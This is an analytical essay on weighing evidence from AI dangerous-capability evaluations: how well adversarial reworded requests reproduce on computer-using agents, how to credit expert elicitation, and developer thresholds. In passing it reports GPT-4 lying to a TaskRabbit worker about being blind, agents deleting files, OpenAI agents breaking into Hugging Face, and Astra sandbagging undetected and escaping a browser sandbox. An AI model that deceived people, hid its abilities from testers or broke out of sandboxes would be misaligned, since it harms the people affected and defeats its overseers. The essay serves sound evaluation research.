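Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied AI agents that operate a computer for a user. They had a program reword ordinary requests until the agent did something unsafe that the user hadn't intended, such as deleting too many files. They then took 152 reworded requests that had made Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku act unsafely and gave each one to the same model five more times. The model acted unsafely again at least once for 87.5% of the requests, and in 57.6% of all the repeat runs.

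The requests behind those averages varied a lot. If every request had a 57.6% chance of working in each run, only about two of the 152 would have failed five times in a row, but 19 did. Some of the 19 probably worked only rarely, and others may never have worked. The researchers chose the requests because each had succeeded once, and a selection like that usually includes some that succeeded by luck.

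A result can also recur without being correct. An AI judge decided which runs were unsafe, and three researchers who reviewed 166 of the successes flagged in the wider study upheld 79.5% of them. If the judge consistently mistakes a harmless action for a dangerous one, the same false success will appear in every rerun.

Saban's audit found the opposite. Saban read papers that reported successful attacks on computer-using agents, wrote imitations by hand from the descriptions, and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All 20 attempts on each model failed. A sample this small rules out only success rates above about 14% for each model, but the original papers had reported rates of 42% to 98%.

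Jones and colleagues reused the exact wording and the same model, but Saban could reuse neither. For four of the six papers in the audit, the original model was no longer available and the researchers hadn't released the exact text of their attacks. Saban states that a 0% success rate for the imitated attacks doesn't establish a 0% rate for the originals, and treats the audit as a comment on how long such findings last, not on the researchers' honesty.

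Saban thinks the wording matters most, because some of the original attacks used computer-optimised text that a person would be unlikely to write. The audit can't establish this because both the model and the wording changed. Saban also ran a small automated search for better wording, which failed in all 50 attempts on each model. With only five tries for each combination of task and starting text, the search was too small to be conclusive, but its results don't support the idea that wording was the main problem. A general lack of skill probably doesn't explain Saban's failures, because another set of handwritten attacks worked on the same two models when they were doing coding tasks, in one case 40 times out of 40.

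Jones and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, where the words stay the same and the model changes. They gave 117 requests that people had verified to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests caused unsafe behaviour at least once. That is a large drop from 87.5%, even allowing for three runs instead of five, but still far from zero.

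Before the assessors in the hypothetical case give the five failures any weight, they need to know what the five experts had to work with. If the experts had the same version of the model and the first expert's exact prompts, the results from Jones and colleagues suggest that they would usually have been able to repeat a real success. If they worked from a verbal description on a later version of the model, anyone should have expected them to fail.

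These rates may be too optimistic for dangerous capabilities. Any computer-using agent can delete files, and the only question is whether it will. Success on a task at the limit of a model's ability is likely to be less stable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the hardest FrontierMath problems in each of two runs but only eight different problems in total, so only four were solved both times. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought that the model had solved the same six problems twice. The two runs used different software, which may account for some of the difference.

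### Can rare skill excuse any failure?

Sceptics have a good reply to the argument about skill. If the first expert's supporters can blame every failure to repeat the result on a lack of skill, no number of failures will count against the claim, even if it is false. People who believe in dowsing can defend it in the same way.

The arithmetic gives the sceptics some support. If the other five had a q of 0.06, their failures were almost no evidence against the capability, but a reported success from one of them would also have been weak evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.06/0.05, or 1.2. Supporters who would have treated a success from one of the five as strong evidence can't dismiss that person's failure as a lack of skill. Agreeing on who counts as a competent tester before anyone starts would hold both sides to the same standard.

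But the reply doesn't show that rare skill is a bad explanation. Some skills are hard to put into words, so a novice who follows an expert's bread recipe may not get the same loaf. And unlike a dowser's excuses, the claim that the first expert has a rare skill can be tested, because assessors can check whether the expert can do it again.

The most direct check is a witnessed repeat. The assessors supply the original version of the model, record every prompt and reply, and watch for moments when the expert gives away part of the answer. They also fix the number of campaigns in advance. If they require at least two successes in four campaigns, an expert with a q of 0.5 passes 69% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time if the model lacks the capability. A pass raises the probability that the model has the capability to about 90%, from the 19% that applied when nobody knew which of the six had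 the skill. A fail lowers it to about 10%, the assessors' original estimate.

A scorer bug that the expert has unknowingly learned to exploit could still produce a pass in all four campaigns. A new task with a new scorer guards against this. It also rules out that the model had memorised a published solution to the original task, or that the expert had worked out the answer and was steering the model towards it. The new task should need the same ability and be about as hard, since a failure on a much harder task wouldn't reveal much. The expert shouldn't see the new task before the test begins.

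A written protocol tests whether someone else can get the same result. The expert writes down what to do at each stage, including how to respond when the model goes wrong, and another tester follows it without help. If that works, the assessors have an independent reproduction and no longer need to settle whether the result depended on rare skill. If it doesn't, the expert may still have a skill they can't put into words, and it becomes more important to have them repeat the result in front of witnesses. A protocol for bringing out a dangerous capability could itself be dangerous, so the assessors would have to limit who sees it.

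The expert may be unable to do any of this if the developer has withdrawn the model. The assessors can still test the experts by giving all six a positive control and counting how many find the capability. If only the first expert succeeds, the supporters will have direct evidence that the five failures in the original case meant little. If all six succeed, the sceptics can fairly say that at least one of the five should have found the capability in the original model if it was there.

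## Does the capability belong to the model or to the model and the expert together?

If the first expert passes a witnessed repeat on a new task, the assessors will know that the expert and the model can do the task together, but they might still not know how much of the work the model did. People have argued since 2023 about the same problem in one of the best-known stories about GPT-4.

### Who did what in the TaskRabbit test

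In the story, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker. Summerfield and colleagues treated the transcript as unavailable, but ARC Evals (now METR), which ran the test, released an edited version in *The TaskRabbit example*. It leaves out the account details and the exact prompts, but shows fairly clearly who did what.

The researchers told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, because it couldn't process images. They told it to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee, and to hire a person to open an account there. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card. GPT-4 had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf, described each page to it in text, and made allowances when its commands were ambiguous.

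GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and hired a worker, who opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate the problem to another copy of itself, which would have had the same limitation. A researcher replaced that reasoning with the observation that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then asked the worker for help.

The worker solved one CAPTCHA, the site presented a second, and the worker asked, half joking, whether "Mary" was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the second CAPTCHA too, but GPT-4 left a five-star review and a tip before going back to enter the answer. By then the puzzle had expired, and GPT-4 never logged in.

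The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in 2023 that the story made GPT-4 look far more independent than it had been, since people had supplied so much of the plan. The usual reply, that nobody suggested the lie, is also correct but concerns a different claim. Mitchell's criticism defeats the claim that GPT-4 could, on its own, think of hiring a person to get past a CAPTCHA and then do it. In this run it needed help with the idea and still failed.

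The reply supports the narrower existence claim that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie that served its task in a situation people had set up. The fake name may have nudged the model towards hiding that it was an AI, but the model itself came up with the lie.

ARC Evals explains that researchers helped the model when it got stuck for reasons that seemed fairly trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of models at the time. In later tests, they changed the model's behaviour only to get past its refusals. An assisted success helps forecast what later models could do, since a slightly better model might not need the hint, but it is misleading to report it as something the current model did alone.

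### "The model can" and "a user can, with the model"

Harding and Sharadin distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse: that a model can do something, and that a user can do it by using the model. In their example, even if a model can't create malware, inexperienced programmers might be able to create it with the model's help, perhaps because they can fix the model's mistakes. Conversely, a model might be able to do a task that most of its users wouldn't know how to ask for. Harding and Sharadin leave the question of when one claim implies the other to another paper.

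It can also be hard to say where the model ends. A modern AI system usually includes a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Harding and Sharadin don't count the scaffold as part of the model, but they admit that this choice is largely a convention. They suggest treating a part of the set-up as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. When a scaffold becomes especially complex, they would count the model and scaffold together as a new model.

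By that rule, the expert isn't part of the model, because different experts do different things and a good one changes approach after every reply. But if someone can reduce the expert's contribution to a fixed list of instructions, a programmer could build the list into the scaffold and run it without the expert. The capability would then belong to the software instead of to the model and expert together.

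Even prompts can count as the user's work. The developers of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, gave every model the same prompts because they considered prompts user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin would rather give each model the prompts that suit it best, but they exclude conditions they call gerrymandered, such as a prompt that reveals the answer.

In the hypothetical case, an expert who tells the model to check its work is providing good conditions, but telling it which component to use may be giving it the answer. Many hints fall between these two. The researcher in the TaskRabbit test didn't solve the CAPTCHA for GPT-4, but did supply the one idea it was missing.

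*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-assisted work, divides human effort into four parts: specifying what is wanted, breaking the task into pieces, checking the results and correcting errors. The TaskRabbit researchers specified the goal, chose the intermediate steps and corrected an error. Checking can also make an enormous difference, even when the person who checks adds nothing to the answer.

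### An expert who never writes a word of the answer

Suppose a task has four steps, the model gets each step right 1% of the time, and it has 100 attempts in total, each at a single step. If every mistake sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about one in a million. Now suppose an expert recognises each correct step and lets the model carry on from there. The chance of finishing rises to 1.8%, about 19,000 times as high, although the model is no better at any of the steps.

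*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks like this one and shows that the risk depends strongly on how much progress a failed attempt erases. In one example, a model is tested and fails ten times at each of four steps. If each mistake sends the model back to the start, this result implies, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, that limit holds for only ten attempts.

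These limits also depend on the assumption that nothing in real use raises any step's success rate above its rate in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues allow for guidance from a user only if it meets this condition, and they note that the test doesn't check whether it does. Good hints would violate the condition by raising the success rate of some steps. A developer who has tested a model thoroughly without an expert therefore can't assume that the results hold when an expert gives hints and saves the model's progress.

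### Pricing the expert's choices

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how much an expert contributes by choosing. They call it *expert best-of-N*, and it works like this:

1. The model writes N candidates for its next action.
2. The evaluators remove duplicates and rank the rest by how probable the model considered them.
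3. An expert goes down the list and picks the first candidate that seems likely to make progress.
4. The model takes that action, and the process starts again from the new position.

Choosing the candidate in position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The formula comes from giving each position a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which makes 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an endless list, these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an expert finishes a task in three steps by choosing the first, second and fifth candidates:

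| Expert's choice | Probability of that position | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1 in 6 | 2.6 |
| Fifth | 1 in 30 | 4.9 |
| All three | 1 in 360 | 8.5 |

Under this method, the model has an estimated 1 in 360 chance, roughly, of completing the task on each attempt without the expert choosing the steps. If that were right, an attacker who could make 1,000 attempts and recognise a success would have a 94% chance of getting at least one.

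Researchers who tried the method on ten tasks in 2024 found they couldn't trust it. The method counts one bit for choosing the first candidate, even when every candidate on the list is correct. Ten trivial steps would therefore add up to at least ten bits, which converts to a success rate of at most 1 in 1,024 even if the model never gets a step wrong. A long, easy task can take as many bits as a short, hard one, so no formula can convert the number of bits alone into the right success rate for both.

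Expert best-of-N gave very inaccurate estimates. The model succeeded in 96% of runs on a task that required it to keep doubling a number, but expert best-of-N put its success rate at 0.4%. The estimate for another task, which the model completed in only 1% of runs, was higher, at 0.8%.

The number of bits also depends on the expert. If one expert chooses the second candidate and another passes it over and chooses the fifth, the same step by the same model counts as 2.6 bits with the first expert and 4.9 with the second. The method gives no margin of error for this variation. It also covers only choices among things the model wrote, so it would not cover the hint in the TaskRabbit test, which a researcher wrote.

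The same critics proposed that the expert first count how many of the candidates make progress and then choose the best one. If three out of ten do, the estimated success rate for that step is 30%, and multiplying the rates for all the steps gives the estimate for the whole task. This method gave 98% for the doubling task, close to the true rate, but 24% for a harder task with a true rate of 58%. It assumes that a candidate the expert rejects could never have led to success, which is a poor assumption for a model that can notice and fix its own mistakes.

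### Can anyone divide the credit?

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measure the value of a component in an AI system, such as a search tool, by how much the component reduces the information someone must add for the system to produce an acceptable answer. Their small experiments covered tools and retrieved documents rather than people, but an expert could in principle count as a component.

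When components interact, the value of each one depends on the order in which you add them. Suppose the expert never succeeds alone, the model never succeeds alone, and the two together succeed half the time. Whichever one you add second gets all the credit. Neither order is better than the other, so in this case it is most accurate to say that the capability belongs to the pair.

The *synergy ratio* proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues is a simpler measure of whether this is happening. It divides the performance of the person and the model together by that of whichever does better alone. Suppose the expert alone succeeds 40% of the time, the model alone 5% and the pair 44%. The ratio is 1.1, so the pair is barely better than the expert. If the expert and the model each succeed 2% of the time alone and the pair succeeds 44% of the time, the ratio is 22.

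Assessors could also measure how much help the model needs. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a test of planning in a simple simulated world, uses a program, OmniBot, to give a model intermediate goals. It records how the model's success rate rises as OmniBot provides more of them, and gives a high score to a model that needs little help. Assessors could similarly put the first expert's hints in a fixed order and give them to the model one at a time. A model that succeeds after one hint out of ten is much closer to having the capability than one that needs nine. The comparison is rougher with a human expert, though, because one hint could be worth more than all the others combined.

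### Clever Hans and other controls

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reliable only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. The questioners unknowingly tensed as he tapped and relaxed slightly when he reached the right number, which told him when to stop.

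An expert can give the same kind of cues in text. Suppose the expert writes "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer and moves on after a right one. A model with no knowledge of the subject, but which changes its answer whenever someone questions it, could finish a four-option multiple-choice test with every final answer correct. This can happen even if the expert is honest, as Nim Chimpsky's trainers were.

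Assessors can keep the expert from steering the model towards a known solution by setting a task whose answer only someone else knows. The expert can still use their knowledge of the field to judge whether a reply is plausible. This control is weaker if the expert can work out the answer during the campaign, so the assessors should also test what the expert can do without the model. For that test, the expert would need the same amount of time, the same ordinary tools and a new version of the task, because they may already have seen a solution to the first version.

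The result can considerably change the calculation for the first report. The 5% false-positive rate (ε) combined five possible errors, each with a 1% chance, and one of them was the expert giving the answer away. Suppose the expert can easily solve such tasks alone, and the assessors decide that the expert would give the answer away in one campaign out of five. That raises ε to 23% and lowers the probability after the first expert's report from 53% to about 22%, even allowing for campaigns on capable models also succeeding this way more often. If the control instead rules out this error, the probability rises only from 53% to 58%, because the other four errors remain possible.

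An expert who can do the task alone hasn't shown that the model can't. The success has just become weaker evidence about the model.

A third control is to give the expert's hints to a weaker model that lacks the capability. If the weaker model succeeds too, the hints probably contained most of the answer. Failure is harder to interpret. The stronger model may have contributed something important, but the weaker one may also have been unable to follow the hints, or its replies may have changed the conversation so that the hints no longer applied. The best weaker model to use is the strongest one that clearly lacks the capability.

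The assessors can also have a novice follow the expert's written protocol with the model. If another expert follows it, as in the reproduction tests described earlier, success might still depend on years of training that both experts share. A novice's success would show that a few pages and the model can replace the expert. But the protocol might be so complete that the model adds nothing, so other novices should try the protocol without the model. If novices succeed only when they have both, the model contributes something the protocol doesn't, and the expert's knowledge is now in a form that people can copy.

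Assessors can remove the expert from one part of the campaign at a time. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system for automated research with seven settings for human involvement, from none to approval of every step. Two of them let a person intervene only before the experiments or only after them. The designers think human expertise matters most at a few important decisions. A similar set-up could show assessors which decisions mattered most in the expert's campaign, and whether the model could learn to make them.

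### What novices got out of a model

We can infer very little about novices from the first expert's success, and the best evidence on novices shows how large the gap can be. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content.

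The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few completions, the difference means nothing by itself. Hong and colleagues had expected rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

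The models seemed to help a little. The group with access did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or even made success less likely. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that uplift studies should be designed to detect. An average effect that large is unlikely for these models and these novices.

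The chat logs contain a possible reason. People got useful step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but for the DNA assembly task the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues think an expert would recognise such mistakes and know what to ask next, while a novice might not. That would also explain why models can beat experts on written biology tests and still give beginners little help in a laboratory. This explanation is reasonable, but the trial didn't test it because it had no group of experts. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better.

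The participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which suggests that they were held back partly by a lack of physical skill, which is hard to learn from text. An expert already has that skill, so for this kind of task the same model could be nearly useless to a beginner but very useful to someone who needs only information.

These findings cover mid-2025 models, which are now well behind the best, and people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the result does show that, without testing novices, assessors can't conclude from an expert's success with a model that novices could succeed with it too.

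### Whose discovery was it?

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. That proportion doesn't show how much the help mattered, because approving a routine step and supplying the key idea could each count as one intervention.

Mathematicians face the same problem when they describe a proof. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a guide to using AI in information theory, argues that labels such as "human-proved" and "AI-proved" hide what happened when a person supplied one crucial step of a mostly AI-generated argument, or the reverse. It recommends describing the main components and where each came from. It also separates origin from verification, so if a person checks a step that an AI system supplied, the step still came from the AI system. In the hypothetical case, the first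 expert can likewise confirm that the model's answer is right without becoming its source.

Records should therefore include what the expert did as well as what the model wrote. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) argues that if an expert's decisive interventions aren't recorded, people will give the model too much credit and lose knowledge they need to reproduce the work. Both concerns apply to the hypothetical case. If the transcript left out the expert's discarded attempts and private calculations, the model would look more capable and the other five experts' failures would be harder to explain.

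Even a full log of the conversation might not show where an idea came from. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for "interesting new examples" of a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, and one of them found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme of this type.

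NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that scientists set the initial direction and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents searched the data and proposed hypotheses. Anthropic claimed to have discovered only the enzyme's link with the repeating pattern, and acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. Nobody has yet established what the biological system does.

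Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings, but it had shared key ones with Claude, which it had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had used this material to train later versions of the model. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

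No public evidence shows that Mestre's work reached the model. If Mestre is right that he found the same thing, the pattern is more likely to be real, since two groups would have found it. But it's still unclear whether Claude worked it out. Anthropic hadn't described its exact prompts, so outsiders couldn't rerun the search. A good test would be to give the same prompts and database to a model from a company that Mestre's group had never shared anything with. If that model also found the pattern, it would show that AI agents can find it without his help. If it didn't, the question would stay open, because the other model might be worse at biology.

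The hypothetical expert could cause the same confusion. Someone who has discussed a problem with a company's models for months before the official campaign may have taught the model the answer, either through training or through a feature that remembers earlier conversations. The assessors should ask about such conversations and use a fresh account. A success that depended on them would show that the model can pass on what an expert taught it. That is still dangerous if the model passes it on to someone else, but it is a much weaker capability than finding the answer.

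### The attacker may be an expert too

The discussion so far has treated the expert's help as something to subtract, but a serious attacker may also be an expert or hire one. If a trained biologist and a model can together make a weapon that neither could make alone, the model's need for the biologist offers little reassurance. On this view, assessors should test what the expert and the model can do together.

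*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks AI systems on a six-level scale by how much human intervention they need, but says the levels don't measure the value of the results. Even a system that depends on people to set its questions could make an important discovery. Likewise, a result can be dangerous however much help the model had.

Vaccaro and colleagues also see a warning sign when people who had no chance of completing a harmful task can do it with a model. Their uplift ratio then divides by zero, and they recommend the highest level of scrutiny. Their example is a novice, but the ratio also divides by zero for an expert who could do all but one step without the model.

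The argument is good, but it depends on what kind of expert the tester is. Someone can be an expert in a dangerous subject, in getting models to perform, or in both. If the first expert succeeded mainly through skill with models, an attacker who is an excellent biologist might not succeed. Needing that skill gives limited protection if it comes down to prompts that anyone can copy, and more if the expert has to make new judgements after each reply.

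The expert's prior ability also matters. A tester who could already do the task alone got no uplift from the model, so assessors should worry most about a success by someone who could almost do it alone but not quite. Assessors can't tell these cases apart without a control in which the expert works alone.

Experts are rarer than novices, but the risk from them isn't necessarily smaller. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 10% to 20% for each of 1,000 experts, and from zero to 0.01% for each of a million novices. If all of them tried, the model would add about 100 successes in each group. Hardly any of them would try, and nobody knows how the share of experts who would try compares with the share of novices. Whoever writes a threshold decides which of these people it is meant to cover.

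If the capability belongs to the model and the expert together, each of the five experts who failed was part of a different pair, so none of them tested quite the same thing as the first expert. The first expert's supporters can use this to explain the failures, but they then have to accept that the success is evidence about only one pair, so they can't claim that the model is dangerous regardless of who uses it.

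If the success was genuine, the six campaigns give a rough estimate of how many skilled people could do this with the model. If the six experts were typical of 1,000 people with similar skills, and each had a fair chance to show what they could do, the 95% interval for one success in six implies that between four and 640 of those people could get the dangerous result.

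## Which capability thresholds could such a result meet, and what action would it justify?

If the first expert's success was genuine, whether it meets a developer's threshold depends mostly on whom the model has to help and how much of the work a person may do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds mainly concern models that help novices or work alone, so one expert's success working closely with a model would meet few of them.

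### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. The table gives the wording most relevant to the hypothetical case.

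| Threshold | Deciding words | What one expert's success could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help for "novice" actors | Suggest it |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical, by helping a person | "enable an expert" | Satisfy it, if the expert couldn't have done it alone |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical, by working alone | "without human intervention" | Nothing |
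| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Suggest it |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Suggest it, if the expert did very little |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Suggest it |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Depends on who the expert is |
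| Anthropic, sabotage by AI | "plausible" | Help to satisfy it |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Nothing |

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology is the only one that a single expert's success could meet almost word for word. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI doesn't specify how many experts must succeed or how often. The word "enable" implies that the expert needed the model, so the assessors would have to test what the expert can do alone. They would also have to argue that success on a harmless stand-in carries over to a weapon.

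Oddly, the more drastic action could follow from a smaller study. To show that a model meets the High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, assessors need evidence about novices, and that could take a trial as large as Hong and colleagues' study of 153 people. A single expert could provide evidence for the Critical threshold in a few weeks, and meeting that threshold could halt development.

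Whether the success counts towards Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold depends heavily on who the expert is. The threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses it by letting that team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. If the first expert is one of those specialists, the success can't show that the model replaces them, because a specialist took part. If the first expert is a recent PhD who would normally have needed such a specialist, the success is much better evidence. So if the first expert's supporters explain the five failures by saying that the first expert has a rare skill, and that skill is rare knowledge of biology, they weaken the case that the model meets this threshold.

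A model can be very useful to attackers without crossing the novel-weapons threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic had revised the threshold's wording two weeks earlier. Under the current wording both conclusions can be true, because a team can get a lot of help from a model and still lack the specialist it needs.

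One expert's success couldn't meet Google DeepMind's uplift-based cybersecurity threshold without a comparison group.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold requires the least evidence. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. One success in a test of sabotage skills might make that plausible. But the threshold also depends on how heavily the organisation relies on the model and what the model can access, which no test can establish.

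None of these thresholds states a success rate, though OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity implies one, because a tool that works once in six campaigns hardly removes a bottleneck to scaling. Under the other thresholds, two people could accept the same evidence about how often a model succeeds and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold. Whoever drafts a threshold could prevent this by specifying the attacker's skill, the time and number of attempts allowed, and the required chance of success.

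OpenAI's procedure also leaves room for judgement. The company first runs automated tests, with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Expert red-teaming is a "deep dive", which provides extra evidence on whether the automated tests were right. If the automated scores are low, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. It may also order a deep dive, and it is supposed to consider all the evidence. The group could therefore act on one expert's success, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

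### Acting before anyone is sure

Developers have several times imposed safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and calls the decision precautionary. Fortune (2025) reports that the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. One OpenAI employee said the company couldn't be sure the model had the capability, but that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

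OpenAI later treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *Risky Business* that other developers take this approach.

The precaution caused fairly little disruption, since OpenAI could still release both models. OpenAI faced a more disruptive decision in 2026 with Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and set up monitoring for every use of the model as an agent.

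Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave some idea of the burden. A significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold, and monitoring OpenAI's most capable models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but that pause followed a July incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

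On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known security flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently published ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

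This is much better evidence than the hypothetical expert has. An exploit is a program, so other people can run it again, and OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers. But the evidence doesn't exactly match the threshold, which requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems. The expert assessments OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system, so the company must have judged that Astra could do the same to others. OpenAI also describes Astra as working without a person guiding each step, which is a weaker condition than working without human intervention. Even for a formal finding, developers evidently don't require the evidence to satisfy every word of a threshold.

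OpenAI still released Astra two days after the finding of Critical, because it judged that the new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

Anthropic has also taken precautions after deciding that a model was below a threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case on the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, rather than rely on the subjective assessments.

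### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

OpenAI's two announcements about Astra concern different questions. Assessors can rule a capability in only if they show that the model probably has it, and rule it out only if they show that the chance it does is acceptably low. One unrepeated success will often leave the probability between these two thresholds, where assessors can do neither.

In the hypothetical case, the assessors put the probability that the model has the capability at 51% if the other five experts were unlikely to find it, and at 4% if they were as good as the first. If the assessors require 90% to rule the capability in and less than 1% to rule it out, both estimates fall between the thresholds, although one is more than ten times the other.

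Getting out of that range can be much easier in one direction than in the other. From 51%, one more success by an independent tester as good as the first expert would raise the probability to 91%. If the assessors can recruit only people like the other five, who had a detection rate (q) of 0.06, they would need about 446 failures after the first expert's report to get below 1%, and they have five. At three weeks each, the remaining failures would take one person about 25 years. If all the other testers were as good as the first expert, eight failures would be enough, so the assessors would need only three more. Finding better testers can therefore take less work than running more campaigns.

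Ruling out a capability is even harder if the model hides its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, but stresses that this happened mostly when the company had told the model to evade monitoring. Still, the possibility of sandbagging makes failed campaigns weaker evidence of safety. OpenAI's framework already treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

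"Cannot rule out" also needs a stated probability. Nobody can rule anything out completely, so a developer who applied the phrase literally would restrict every model and never release one. If the phrase means that the chance is above some limit, outsiders need to know the limit, and OpenAI didn't publish one for Astra.

The burden of proof matters as much as the wording of the threshold, because whoever has to prove their case usually loses when the evidence is unclear. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under a rule like that, the first expert's success only has to cast doubt on the claim that the model is far from dangerous, not prove that it is dangerous. A 4% chance might be enough to cast that doubt.

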